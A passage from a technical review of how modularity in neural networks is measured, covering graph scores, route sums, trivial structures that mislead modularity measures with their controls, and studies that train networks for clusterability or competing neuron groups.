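Graph scores such as Q are calculated from individual connections, but an input usually affects an output along several routes at once. In the rotated version of the two-track network, every neuron in the extra layer connects to both outputs, and Q falls to 0.07 for the grouping described earlier. The route from a to y2 through n1 has a strength of 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.48, and the route through n2 has a strength of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. These cancel, so a has no effect on y2. When we add up the routes with the signs of their weights, the tracks are still separate.

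The same sum can be calculated for a whole network by multiplying W, the table of all its weights, by itself. Each entry of the result, W², is the total strength of the two-step routes between a pair of neurons, where a route's strength is the product of its weights. W³ gives the same total for three-step routes, and so on. W² can be the same for networks with different wiring, and it can differ between networks with the same mix of weights.

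In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca used this idea to compare recurrent networks with the tasks they had learned. The networks had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 16 outputs, and each input sequence lasted five time steps. In the simplest task, the inputs were four groups of four noisy numbers, and the network had to report the average of each group. An ideal solution links each output only to the inputs of its own group. In other tasks, the network had to add, subtract or multiply these averages.

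The researchers added up the routes from inputs to outputs with this formula:

R = Σ (αW*)ᵏ, for k = 2 to 6

W* is W divided by its largest eigenvalue, and α is 0.8, which gives longer routes less weight. They then compared both R and the recurrent weights (those between hidden neurons) with the ideal solution. The correlations, averaged over ten networks per task, were:

| Task | Multi-step routes | Recurrent weights |
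|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.989 | 0.238 |
| Subtraction | 0.990 | 0.194 |
| Addition | 0.935 | 0.098 |
| Multiplication | 0.921 | 0.031 |

The routes clearly recover the task's structure, but the low correlations for the recurrent weights are harder to interpret because hidden neurons have no natural order. Recurrent weights that formed four perfect groups could still correlate poorly with the ideal solution if the neurons were listed in a different order. The routes do not have this problem, because they run between inputs and outputs, whose order is fixed. A fairer test would first search the recurrent weights for the best partition.

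Another experiment separated the routes by length. Longer routes carry inputs that arrived earlier, and the inputs contained a useful signal only at alternate time steps. The four groups appeared in routes with an even number of steps, which carried the signal. Routes with an odd number of steps carried only noise and showed at most faint blocks that served no purpose in the task. These blocks probably appeared because all the longer routes pass through the same recurrent weights. The sums therefore describe the paths that the weights make available, including some that carry nothing useful.

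Sharma and colleagues suggest applying the method to networks like those of Béna and Goodman to learn why modular wiring sometimes doesn't produce modular function. They caution that their own tasks were modular by design and that the formula assumes signals spread and fade in a particular way.

### Neurons that switch off

Adding up routes also ignores whether the neurons along them are active. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its total is negative, so no route through it carries a signal for that input. Two groups with identical wiring can therefore do separate jobs by being active on different inputs.

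Here is a small example. A network receives a number x between 0 and 1 and a context c that is either 0 or 1:

A = ReLU(x − c)
B = ReLU(x + c − 1)
y = A − B

In context 0, A equals x, B is 0 and the output is x. In context 1, A is 0, B equals x and the output is −x. Silencing A makes the output wrong only in context 0, and silencing B makes it wrong only in context 1, which is a double dissociation. But A and B connect to the same inputs and the same output, always with a strength of 1. They differ only in the signs of some weights and in B's bias of −1, and neither Q nor the n-cut depends on signs or biases.

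*Functional Modularity in Mind and Machine* studies functional modules of this kind by relating ReLU networks to gated deep linear networks, which replace ReLUs with gates that switch whole pathways on and off. In the gated network, a functional module becomes an explicit pathway.

*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds a gated linear network that imitates the switching in a particular ReLU network, and shows that the ReLU network learns faster if it reuses neurons across contexts. Single neurons then respond to a mixture of features, so they would score low on a measure of whether each neuron serves only one feature or context. But the neurons still form structured subnetworks that the network reuses, and in one setup a simple clustering algorithm recovered the correct modules.

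### Where the differences come from

The two-track network shows how the choice of measure and data can change the answer. The table gives the highest-Q grouping of the hidden neurons in three cases. "Copied" means x3 always equals x1 and x4 always equals x2.

| Network | Weights | Covariance | Output sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, independent inputs | h1 h2, h3 h4 | h1 h2, h3 h4 | h1 h2, h3 h4 |
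| Original, copied inputs | h1 h2, h3 h4 | no separate groups | h1 h2, h3 h4 |
| Outputs u and v, independent inputs | h1 h2, h3 h4 | h1 h2, h3 h4 | h1 h3, h2 h4 |

All three measures agree only in the first case. At least five choices can make them disagree.

Measures can disagree because they are computed from different things, such as weights, activations or outputs, and each score describes only what goes into it. With outputs u and v, grouping the whole graph by inputs gives a Q of 0.33, and grouping it by outputs gives 0.17. The first value is higher partly because eight of the 12 edges come from the inputs and only four lead to the outputs. Q describes only the general community structure, so *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* adds separate measures of how distinctly groups relate to inputs and outputs.

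Some measures depend on the data as well as the weights. Copying the inputs lowers the best Q for covariance from 0.5 to 0, although the weights are the same. Derivatives can also change with the data, because they are averaged over a dataset and a ReLU neuron responds to only some inputs.

Q depends on its null model and on the threshold applied to the similarities. With copied inputs, identical neurons, such as h1 and h3, have a covariance of 0.056, and all other pairs have a covariance of 0.028. If we group identical neurons together, half of the total similarity falls inside the groups. This is the fraction expected under Q's null model, so Q is 0. If we first discard all similarities below 0.03, only the identical pairs remain and Q rises to 0.5.

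Thresholds matter in larger systems too. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) simulated networks of biological neurons, inferred connections from their activity, and divided the modularity of the inferred network by that of the real wiring. A ratio of 1 means the two modularity values are equal. The ratio changed with the kind of activity and with the threshold, which sets how strong a statistical link must be to count as a connection. When the real wiring was highly modular, only extremely strict thresholds would have reproduced its modularity.

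**The unit.** Grouping neurons can miss a separation between subspaces, as Saha and colleagues found in tanh networks.

Measures can disagree because they score different groups of units. A researcher can fix the groups before measuring or search for the best groups under each measure. Testing fixed groups can miss modules elsewhere. Béna and Goodman acknowledge this limitation in their own study, which tested only the two groups built into the wiring, and they cite Hod and colleagues as evidence that function can separate without modular structure. Searching avoids this limitation but may return different groups for each measure, in which case the scores don't describe the same proposed modules.

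### Agreement in one setting and not another

The last of these choices helps explain why Béna and Goodman's functional measures followed similar trends, while those of Lange and colleagues often found different modules. Béna and Goodman fixed two groups and two sub-tasks, and used each measure to answer the same question about them. In the 2025 version, the three measures were also less independent than their names suggest, because they all relied on the modules' hidden activity. Even the ablation test used a new readout, trained to identify the digits from that activity, instead of the network's own output.

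The architecture also made the measures likely to agree. In the first experiment of the 2025 version, each module had its own input image and its own output, so neurons that shared inputs usually shared outputs too. In a fully connected digit classifier, every neuron in the first hidden layer can receive every pixel, and every neuron in the last hidden layer can affect every class, so neurons with similar inputs need not have similar effects on the outputs.

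Lange and colleagues think that upstream and downstream measures may agree better in larger models and on more structured tasks. The example with outputs u and v suggests that the kind of structure will matter. Its inputs form two distinct pairs, but the measures still disagree because each output depends on both pairs. The measures agree in the original two-track network because each pair of inputs feeds its own output.

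## Can a network score as modular without being so?

A high modularity score can come from the scale of the weights, from neurons that do nothing, or from chance. Each family of measures has trivial failure cases like these, some of which hide real modules instead of creating false ones. Most are easy to build in a small network, where we can calculate the score by hand and check which control detects the error.

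### Rescaling neurons

Take a ReLU network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, every weight has size 1, and the biases are zero. No grouping of this network has a Q above 0, and the lowest n-cut for two groups is 1.

Now multiply the weights into h1 and h2 by 10 and divide the weights out of them by 10. For h3 and h4, do the reverse. A ReLU neuron with ten times the input has ten times the activation, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel this exactly, so every output stays the same. But the strong connections now join the inputs to h1 and h2, and h3 and h4 to the outputs. If we group the network that way, 160 of the 161.6 units of connection weight lie inside the groups:

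| | Original | Rescaled | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into h1 and h2 | 1 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Weights out of h1 and h2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.41 |
| Weights into h3 and h4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| Weights out of h3 and h4 | 1 | 10 | 1.41 |
| Best Q | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Lowest n-cut for two groups | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

The two groups are useless as modules, since one contains all the inputs and the other all the outputs, and neither can compute anything without the other.

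Comparing the network with shuffled copies does not reveal the problem, because shuffling breaks up the neuron-by-neuron arrangement of large and small weights. Only about one copy in 800,000 would have an n-cut as low as the rescaled network's, so the rescaled network would score high on relative clusterability.

The last column shows a control that works. Filan and colleagues multiply each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor chosen so that their squares sum to 2. They then divide the neuron's outgoing weights by the same factor to keep the network's function the same. Networks that differ only in the scale of their hidden neurons end up with identical weights. Filan and colleagues introduced this step for networks they trained to be clusterable, but one can apply it to any ReLU MLP before scoring it.

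Some measures need no correction. The path products that Patil and colleagues calculated stay the same, because the factors of 10 cancel on every path. The normalized similarity measures that Lange and colleagues used also stay the same, because they divide out the scale of each neuron, but the unnormalized versions change.

### Silent neurons

A neuron that never activates has no effect on the outputs, but its weights still count in the graph. This is how the earlier neuron d lowered the Q of the two-track network. With larger weights, a silent neuron can dominate the score. Suppose we add a neuron with a bias of −10 and connect it to all four inputs and both outputs with weights of 2. Each input is at most 1, so the neuron's total input, including the bias, is at most 8 − 10 = −2, and its activation is always 0. But it accounts for half of all the connection weight. The best Q falls from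 0.5 to 0.22, and the n-cut for two groups rises from 0 to 0.53, although the two tracks work exactly as before.

Silent neurons can also make a network score as more modular. If the inputs of the fully connected network lie between 0 and 1, we can add a neuron with a bias of −20 that connects only to the first input and the first output, with weights of 16. This neuron never becomes active either. The network previously had no good partition, but grouping the new neuron with that input and output gives a Q of 0.37 and an n-cut of 0.25.

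Neither pruning nor normalizing solves this problem. Pruning the smallest weights removes these neurons' weights last, because they are the largest in the network. Normalizing makes the problem worse because it also rescales the bias, which would increase the outgoing weights of the neuron in the two-track network from 2 to about 15.

What does work is to run the network on data, record the activations and delete any neuron that is always at zero. Patil and colleagues do something similar when they remove neurons before connections. They score each hidden neuron by:

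|∂L/∂a × a|

Here a is the neuron's activation and L is the loss. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the activation were set to zero. A neuron whose activation is always 0 scores exactly 0, so it is among the first to be removed.

However, deleting silent neurons can remove ones that become active under other conditions. The backup neuron in the ablation example was silent until h1 failed, so a graph without it describes how the intact network works but not how the network responds to damage. A neuron that is silent on one dataset may also be active on another.

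### Small fragments

The n-cut counts every group equally, however little connection weight it contains. Suppose we add one input and one hidden neuron to the original fully connected network, connected only to each other, with a weight of 0.001. If this pair forms one group and the original network the other, no edge crosses between the groups and the n-cut falls from 1 to 0. The network appears perfectly clusterable, though the original network, which still does all the computation, is as hard to divide as before. Q is hardly affected because it weights each group by its share of the connection weight, and the same partition has a Q of about 0.00006.

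Some of the networks that Filan and colleagues trained with an L2 penalty had n-cuts close to zero, apparently because small groups of neurons had almost no connection to the rest. They felt that these scores did not reflect the bulk of the network, so they retrained until the n-cut was well above zero. Their L2 results therefore describe only networks that did not break up in this way. An alternative is to delete the fragments, score what remains, and report how much connection weight each group holds.

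The shuffled copies need the same treatment, but Filan and colleagues don't describe applying it to them. For the VGG networks trained with an L1 penalty and then pruned, the n-cut averaged 4.70, compared with 0.74 for their shuffled copies. Fragments may explain why the copies' n-cuts are so low. If so, the comparison makes the trained networks look less clusterable than they are.

### High Q by chance

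The null model in Q's formula corrects for chance only if researchers choose the partition in advance. Instead, they search a huge number of partitions and report the best, and even a random graph contains some clumps that such a search can find.

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, calculated how large this effect is. One of their examples is a graph of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of being linked, which gives about 400 links. If we divide the nodes into seven equal groups without looking at the links, each group contains about 8 links and Q is close to 0. But there is typically some division into seven groups that puts about 36 links inside each. In that division, 63% of the links lie inside the groups, compared with the one-seventh expected by chance, so Q is about 0.49.

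Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real modules. This graph is clearly modular by that common rule of thumb, but they also warn that the value means little without a comparison with random graphs of the same size.

The effect is strongest in sparse graphs. Guimerà and colleagues give an approximate formula for the best Q of a random graph with S nodes and a link probability of p:

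Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/pS)^(2/3)

The product pS is roughly the average number of links per node. With more links, the random differences between groups even out and Q falls. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* extends the calculation to graphs in which some nodes have many more links than others. The best Q is then proportional to the average of √k divided by the average of k, where k is a node's number of links. If all nodes have similar numbers of links, removing 90% of the links at random therefore roughly triples the Q that chance produces. Researchers often prune neural networks before measuring modularity, so a pruned network may have a higher Q than its unpruned version only because it is sparser.

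The control is to run the same search on random networks and compare the best values. The random networks must have the same layers as the original, because layering alone can raise Q, as it did in the uniform six-layer network. A uniform network with 100 layers of ten neurons has a Q of 0.81 when cut into ten blocks of ten layers. The formula above gives only about 0.20 for a random graph with the same number of nodes and links, so the network would seem highly modular by that comparison. Shuffling the weights within each layer leaves Q unchanged, which shows that the score comes from the layering.

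Even a network that beats the right random networks need not have modules with recognizable functions, as the networks that memorized random labels showed.

### Modules too small for Q to find

Searching for the highest Q can also merge modules that are plainly separate. Fortunato and Barthélemy illustrate this with a ring of 30 groups of five nodes. Every node is linked to all the others in its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. Treating each group as its own module gives a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs raises Q to 0.888.

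This happens because Q compares the number of links between two groups with the number expected by chance, which shrinks as the network grows. In a large enough network, chance predicts less than one link between two small groups, so a single real link counts as evidence that they belong together. Groups joined by single links can go undetected when they have fewer than about √(L/2) internal links, where L is the number of links in the network. The ring has 330 links, so the threshold is about 12.8, and each group has only 10. Modules with more links to the outside can go undetected even when they contain up to a quarter of all the links in the network.

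Copies of the tracks in the two-track network behave in the same way. If we arrange 20 tracks, each with six connections, in a ring and join each to the next by one connection of weight 1, treating each track as its own module gives a Q of 0.81, and merging them in pairs gives 0.83. The search would therefore find at most ten modules in a network with 20. If no connections joined the tracks, merging them would never raise Q, but trained networks that haven't been pruned rarely have completely separate parts.

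Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend looking inside each module the search finds. This works well in the ring of tracks. A merged pair, searched in isolation, splits into its two tracks with a Q of 0.42. A single track searched in isolation has no partition with a Q above 0, so the process stops there. In a larger network, each new split would need its own comparison with chance, since the pieces become smaller and sparser.

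Another option is to use a different score, such as the Constant Potts Model, which compares each group with a fixed density of links instead of an expectation that depends on the whole network. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) reports a proof by Traag and colleagues that this score is free of the resolution limit under their definition, while Q is not. The paper adds that this definition does not fully cover the problem that Fortunato and Barthélemy raised.

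### Masks in untrained networks

A weight mask can make a network look specialized even if the network has never learned anything. Suppose a network has the same inputs and outputs as the two-track network, but has 40 hidden neurons and weights that are each +1 or −1 at random, so its outputs are meaningless. A mask can still make it compute y1 = |x1 − x2| if one hidden neuron has weights of +1 from x1, −1 from x2 and +1 to y1, and another has the first two signs reversed. The mask keeps those six weights and switches off the rest.

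Each neuron has a one in eight chance of suiting the first role and the same chance of suiting the second. A network with 40 neurons therefore has about a 99% chance of containing both. The same is true for y2. The two masks would share no weights, since one uses only connections from x1 and x2 to y1, and the other uses only connections from x3 and x4 to y2. Each would perform its own sub-task perfectly and fail at the other, so these tests would score a random network as perfectly specialized.

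This also happens in real networks, though less completely. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues trained masks on networks with frozen random weights, and the masked networks performed well above chance. The masks did best on handwritten digits and worse on harder tasks. Csordás and colleagues think that trained networks are less vulnerable to this, because training has already tuned the weights to the task. Their masks also learn from part of the original training data, so the easiest solution to find should be the one the network already has.

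The simplest control is to train masks on an untrained copy of the network, with the same penalty, and measure how well they perform. Masking only some of the layers can also expose a computation that the mask has created. If we mask only the weights into the outputs of the random network, the chosen neurons receive x3 and x4 again and y1 is wrong. Masking only the first layer would miss the problem, because the chosen neurons would still compute the right differences and the others would be silent, so it is safer to test both halves separately, as Csordás and colleagues did.

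### Duplicate neurons

Lange and colleagues warned that copies of neurons can raise Q for correlated activity without adding any modules. The same copies can hide an important function in an ablation test.

Suppose the inputs are 0 or 1 and the network must classify whether x1 and x2 differ. Its output counts as yes if y1 is above 0.25. We replace h1 with two exact copies, each with an outgoing weight of 0.5 instead of 1, and do the same for h2. When the inputs differ, y1 is still 1, and it stays at 0.5 or higher if we silence any one of the four neurons, so every classification is still correct. If we silence both copies of h1, the network fails whenever x1 is 1 and x2 is 0.

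As with the backup neuron, one remedy is to silence the copies together, identifying them by their nearly identical activations. Another is to measure the output instead of the accuracy. In this example, y1 falls from 1 to 0.5 when one copy is missing, but the accuracy doesn't change because 0.5 is still above the cutoff of 0.25.

Duplicates cause a different problem for masks, which Csordás and colleagues ran into with the SCAN commands. Their LSTM at first represented each word by a long list of numbers, so the network had many redundant ways to pass the word to the hidden layer. During mask training, no single weight was needed often, so the probability of keeping each one fell. The final cutoff at 0.5 then removed all the weights between the input and the hidden layer. For example, if ten interchangeable weights each have a 30% chance of being on, at least one is on 97% of the time, so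 the network works during mask training, but the final mask drops all ten. Csordás and colleagues solved the problem by shortening the lists to 16 numbers.

Running the final mask on its sub-task would catch such a failure. Milder redundancy may show up only as a difference between masks trained with different seeds, because each mask may keep a different copy. Csordás and colleagues note that dropout should encourage such redundancy, but they found 93% agreement between seeds in a network trained without dropout.

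### Separate outputs after shared computation

A double dissociation can also reflect nothing more than separate output weights. Suppose both outputs of a network use the same two hidden neurons:

y1 = h1 + h2
y3 = 3h1 + 3h2

The network computes |x1 − x2| once, and y3 is three times y1. Each output's mask keeps the four weights into the hidden neurons and the two weights into that output. With the mask for y1, the network computes y1 correctly and y3 is 0. With the mask for y3, it computes y3 correctly and y1 is 0. Removing only the two weights into y1 sets y1 to 0 and leaves y3 unchanged. Any network with separate outputs would pass these tests.

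Csordás and colleagues avoided this in their image classifiers by keeping the output layer the same for all masks. If we do that here, the two masks are identical and the dissociation disappears. Separate inputs have a similar effect. In the double-addition network that Csordás and colleagues edited to force reuse, the masks still shared nothing in the first and last layers, because each pair of numbers had its own inputs and outputs. Overlap in those layers therefore doesn't show whether the network shares its computation.

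Subspaces offer no protection. Suppose a layer holds a = |x1 − x2| and b = |x3 − x4|, and the outputs are their sum and their difference:

s = a + b
t = a − b

Both outputs need both tracks. But if we remove the part of the activations along the direction (1, 1), s becomes 0 and t stays correct. Removing the part along (1, −1) does the opposite. At this layer, the network perfectly passes the double dissociation test that Saha and colleagues use. The result comes only from the weights into s and t, which are perpendicular. If we instead remove a direction from the inputs, before the ReLUs, any removal that changes s also changes t.

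To learn about the computation itself, a test should therefore act before the last nonlinear step, or compare tasks that share the same outputs. It also helps to check whether the spared and damaged tasks differ completely or only in degree. Shi and colleagues extracted subnetworks that kept some accuracy on tasks for which they had not been selected, in amounts that varied between families of tasks. They attribute this to computations that the tasks share. Separate output weights alone would not explain the remaining accuracy, since cutting the weights into an output leaves no performance on that output's task.

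### Training a network to score well

Trivial structure is a greater danger if a modularity score is part of the training objective. Rescaling neurons in certain ways lowers the n-cut without affecting the network's outputs. Ordinary training doesn't particularly favor such rescaling, but training that rewards a low n-cut does.

Filan and colleagues faced this problem when they penalized the small eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, which are close to zero if a graph almost splits into pieces. In the fully connected example, rescaling lowers the second-smallest eigenvalue from 1 to 0.02. They expected the penalty to cause this kind of rescaling, which they say does not make a network "more modular in any real sense", so they normalized the weights after every training step.

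They tested the penalty on networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, which learned to classify digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The penalty applied to the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. The averages over ten networks in each condition were:

| Penalty | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
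| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Before pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut, but it lowered the n-cut of the shuffled copies even more. Arranging the same weights at random would usually have given a better score. The improvement therefore came from a different mix of large and small weights, not from sorting the neurons into groups. After pruning, the penalized networks beat their copies by 0.80 on average, compared with 0.32 for networks trained without the penalty, so the arrangement of the weights had improved too. Filan and colleagues did not test whether the resulting clusters had separate functions.

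Normalizing the weights blocks only one shortcut to a high modularity score. A hidden neuron connected only to a corner pixel forms a separate piece of the graph with that pixel, which adds an eigenvalue of zero. If the pixel is black in every image, losing it barely affects the network's performance, and three such pieces would bring all three penalized eigenvalues to zero. Information measures have other shortcuts, such as a group that mostly produces noise, which appeared in one of the networks that Tomoda and colleagues trained.

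A high modularity score is therefore weak evidence of modularity by itself if training optimized that score. The network also needs to do well on a measure that was not part of the training objective, such as whether ablating one module impairs some functions and spares others.

The table lists the trivial structures with the controls for each. The row on correlated inputs refers to the earlier example of copied inputs.

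| Measure | Trivial structure | Error | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q and n-cut | Rescaled neurons | Looks more modular | Normalize the weights into each neuron |
| Q and n-cut | Silent neurons | Either direction | Delete neurons that are never active on the data |
| n-cut | Small fragments | Looks more modular | Delete fragments and report group sizes |
| n-cut against shuffled copies | Fragments in the copies | Looks less modular | Treat the copies in the same way |
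| Best Q | Random clumps in a sparse graph | Looks more modular | Run the same search on random networks |
| Best Q | Layers | Looks more modular | Shuffle weights within each layer |
| Best Q | Many small modules | Finds too few modules | Search again inside each module |
| Weight masks | Random weights that happen to suffice | Looks more specialized | Train masks on an untrained copy, and mask only some layers |
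| Weight masks | Duplicate weights | Omits weights that matter | Test the final mask and compare seeds |
| Ablation | Duplicate neurons | Hides a function | Silence the copies together |
| Masks and ablation | Separate output weights | Looks more modular | Hold the output layer fixed |
| Mutual information | Correlated inputs | Looks less modular | Replace one group's activity and measure the response |
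| Any score used in training | Whatever improves the score most cheaply | Looks more modular | Use a measure that was not part of the training |

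## Which measure does a claim about interpretability need?

A measure can work as intended and still be the wrong evidence for what a researcher wants to say. When researchers say that a network has interpretable modules, they may mean any of four things:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| This part can be understood on its own | Changing the rest of the network barely affects what the part does | A low n-cut |
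| Removing this part removes this ability | Ablation harms this ability much more than others, and retraining does not quickly restore it | A large drop in overall accuracy |
| The network reuses this part for one job | Masks for different tasks keep the same weights, or activity transplanted into the part affects all the tasks as predicted | The part works after a researcher rewires it |
| The weights alone reveal the parts | Groups found from the weights do better than random groups on functional tests | A better score than shuffled copies |

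Even the last claim needs a functional test, because it says that the groups found in the weights are the network's working parts.

### One network, several answers

We can change the two-track network so that its second output shows how much further apart x3 and x4 are than x1 and x2:

y1 = h1 + h2
y2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)

If the first pair of inputs differs by 0.5 and the second by 0.8, y1 is 0.5 and y2 is 0.3.

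The neurons h1 and h2 can be understood on their own. They receive only x1 and x2, so nothing elsewhere in the network can change what they compute. But removing them does not remove just one ability. With zero ablation and independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared errors are:

| Silenced neurons | Error in y1 | Error in y2 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 0.167 | 0.067 |
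| h3 and h4 | 0 | 0.056 |

Silencing h1 and h2 harms y2 more than silencing h3 and h4 does, although h3 and h4 serve only y2.

The network computes |x1 − x2| once and uses it for both outputs, so it passes the test for reuse. The masks for y1 and y2 both keep all four weights into h1 and h2. Transplanting activations also provides evidence of reuse. If we replace the activations of h1 and h2 with those from an input whose first pair differs by 0.2, y1 becomes 0.2 and y2 becomes 0.6, as expected if both outputs rely on the same difference.

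If several tasks depend on the same part, ablating it harms all of them, so a reused part fails a test for selective ablation effects. A failed double dissociation is therefore not evidence against reuse.

The weights are less conclusive. Two connections now cross between the tracks, which lowers Q from 0.5 to 0.36, but the score does not show that one track's result is used for both outputs.

A transplant can also mislead if the researcher adds new connections. In the original two-track network, we could route x3 and x4 through h1 and h2 and get the correct y2, although the network itself uses h3 and h4 to compute it.

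### Does the ability come back?

Ablation shows what a network cannot do immediately after losing a part. If the aim is to remove a dangerous ability permanently, it also matters how easily further training would restore it.

Suppose we cut the two weights that lead from h1 and h2 to y1 in the original two-track network. Then y1 is always 0 and y2 is still correct, so the ablation looks perfectly selective. But h1 and h2 still compute the difference, and retraining only those two weights would restore y1. If we delete h1 and h2 instead, retraining cannot restore y1 without losing y2, because each output needs two hidden neurons.

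Large networks usually have spare capacity and may relearn an ability from scratch even after a thorough removal, so the retraining test needs a comparison with a similar network that never had the ability. If the ablated network relearns the ability much faster than the comparison network learns it, the ablation probably left in place much of what the network used for the ability. Freezing most of the network might not prevent relearning, since *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* reported that fine-tuning can succeed with many different small sets of weights.

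Causal tests such as these are the standard for claims about what a part does, because the researcher changes the part and observes the result. Their results still depend on the replacement values and the chosen tasks, and self-repair can hide a part's importance. The tests also take much more work than computing a structural score, especially if there are thousands of possible groups to test.

### Structural scores as a screen

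Clustering a network by its weights requires no data and no runs of the network, so it is an easy way to choose which groups to test.

Hod and colleagues propose using it to screen for groups of neurons that people might be able to understand. Their ablation results support this use, since the clusters included more groups of high importance than chance would produce. Repeating some of the experiments with 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16 gave similar results.

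Clustering can be a useful screen even if some clusters turn out to be unimportant, and the typical cluster was not always more important than a random group. For example, if 20% of clusters and 5% of random groups were worth studying, a researcher would have to examine about 50 clusters to find ten worth studying, or about 200 random groups.

A screen can also miss modules. Weight-based clustering assigns whole neurons to groups, so it would not find two functions that occupy different subspaces of the same neurons. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that a network has no modules.

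### Training networks to have separate clusters

Filan and colleagues hoped that controlling clusterability would make networks easier to interpret by dividing them into meaningful clusters. An early test seemed to support this. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, reported that clusters trained to be separate learned different and smaller circuits (the parts of a network that produce particular behaviours) for the classes of CIFAR-10. Golechha and colleagues withdrew the paper in July 2025, explaining that some of their interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques had not scaled well.

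The corrected results appear in a paper by a larger team, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They measured clusterability in a layer as:

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

With k equal clusters, a random layer scores about 1/k. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the best division found into two clusters scored only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for chance. Because C squares the weights, small crossing weights have little effect on it. If two equal clusters had crossing weights a tenth as large as the inside ones, C would be 0.99, although 9% of the total connection weight would cross between clusters.

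The researchers divided the neurons into four arbitrary groups of equal size and rewarded a high C during training. A one-layer transformer trained this way learned modular addition perfectly, and all its trained components were completely separated into these groups.

They then tested function by silencing every cluster except one (the ON test), to see whether that cluster was sufficient for a task, and by silencing a single cluster (the OFF test), to see whether it was necessary. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks. However, groups of neurons in a network trained without the reward also specialized in particular classes. In Gemma, a language model they fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the clusters did not specialize in categories of question with or without the reward, and the clustered model performed worse.

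The results for GPT-2 are harder to interpret. When each of the four clusters was switched on alone, usually only one or two could predict a given sample in the clustered model, while three or four often could in the ordinary model. The clusters might have divided the samples between them, or each might have become less capable. Another test favours the second explanation, because no single cluster of the clustered model could solve 80% of the samples, a much worse result than for the ordinary model.

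The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues removed every connection that did not contribute to recognizing a given CIFAR-10 class and counted the remaining parameters. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25% more parameters on average, so those in the clustered network were about 38% smaller. The reward discouraged only 1,024 connections in a network of 271,424 parameters, too few to explain the difference directly, so training must have reorganized other parts of the network as well.

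However, circuit size is only a proxy for understanding. A smaller circuit has fewer parts to examine, but each may be just as hard to explain. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". They suspect that their measure works at the wrong level of detail. Another possible reason is that they applied the measure to one table of weights at a time, so layers without the reward could still mix the clusters' signals.

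In the earlier *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark assigned each neuron a position in space and penalized long connections. They report that, on simple tasks, the resulting modules are visible to the naked eye and reveal how formulas are composed. This is some evidence of better human understanding, but the researchers were the judges and the tasks were simple enough to check against a known answer. Soligo and colleagues adapted the penalty to reinforcement learning and added a separate step to work out what the modules did.

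### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, tried to produce specialization without restricting the weights. They divided a layer into groups and, for each image, kept only the group with the strongest activity. One loss term rewarded a clear winner for each image, and a second rewarded equal use of the groups across images, which prevents one group from winning every time. Neither term used the class labels.

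Their main network was a convolutional classifier with three fully connected hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. With four competing groups in the second of these layers, its accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network and 57.7% for one trained with the clusterability reward.

The researchers measured how much information the winning group gives about an image's class. This mutual information was 0.94 bits for the competing groups, 0.05 for the ordinary network and 0.07 for the clustered one, out of a maximum of 2 bits for four groups. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, also shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

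To test whether the groups mattered causally, they assigned each class to the group that most often won on its images, then ablated that group. The drops in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Training | Hidden layer | Drop on the group's own classes | Drop on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Second | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Clusterability | Second | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
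| Ordinary | Second | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Competition | Third | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |
| Clusterability | Third | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |

In the second layer, competition raised mutual information 18-fold compared with an ordinary network, but hardly changed the difference between the drop on a group's own classes and the drop on other classes. A researcher who relied on mutual information would therefore conclude that competition had created specialized modules, but one who relied on the difference would not. Competition does somewhat better on the ratio of the first drop to the second, which was 2.0, compared with 1.5 in the ordinary network and 2.4 in the clustered one. In the third layer, competition did best by either standard.

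Mutual information probably rose so much because the training rewarded something close to it. The training favored a clear winning group for each image and equal use of the groups, which together make the winner informative about the image. The reward did not use the labels, but the ablation test is still the more independent evidence. It also shows why a control matters, since even arbitrary blocks of an ordinary layer produced a difference of over 10 points.

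The clustered network had a large difference in the second layer, but its groups had very unequal numbers of classes, equivalent to about 2.5 equally used groups in that layer and 1.7 in the third. The competing groups were used almost equally, equivalent to 3.99 equally used groups out of 4.

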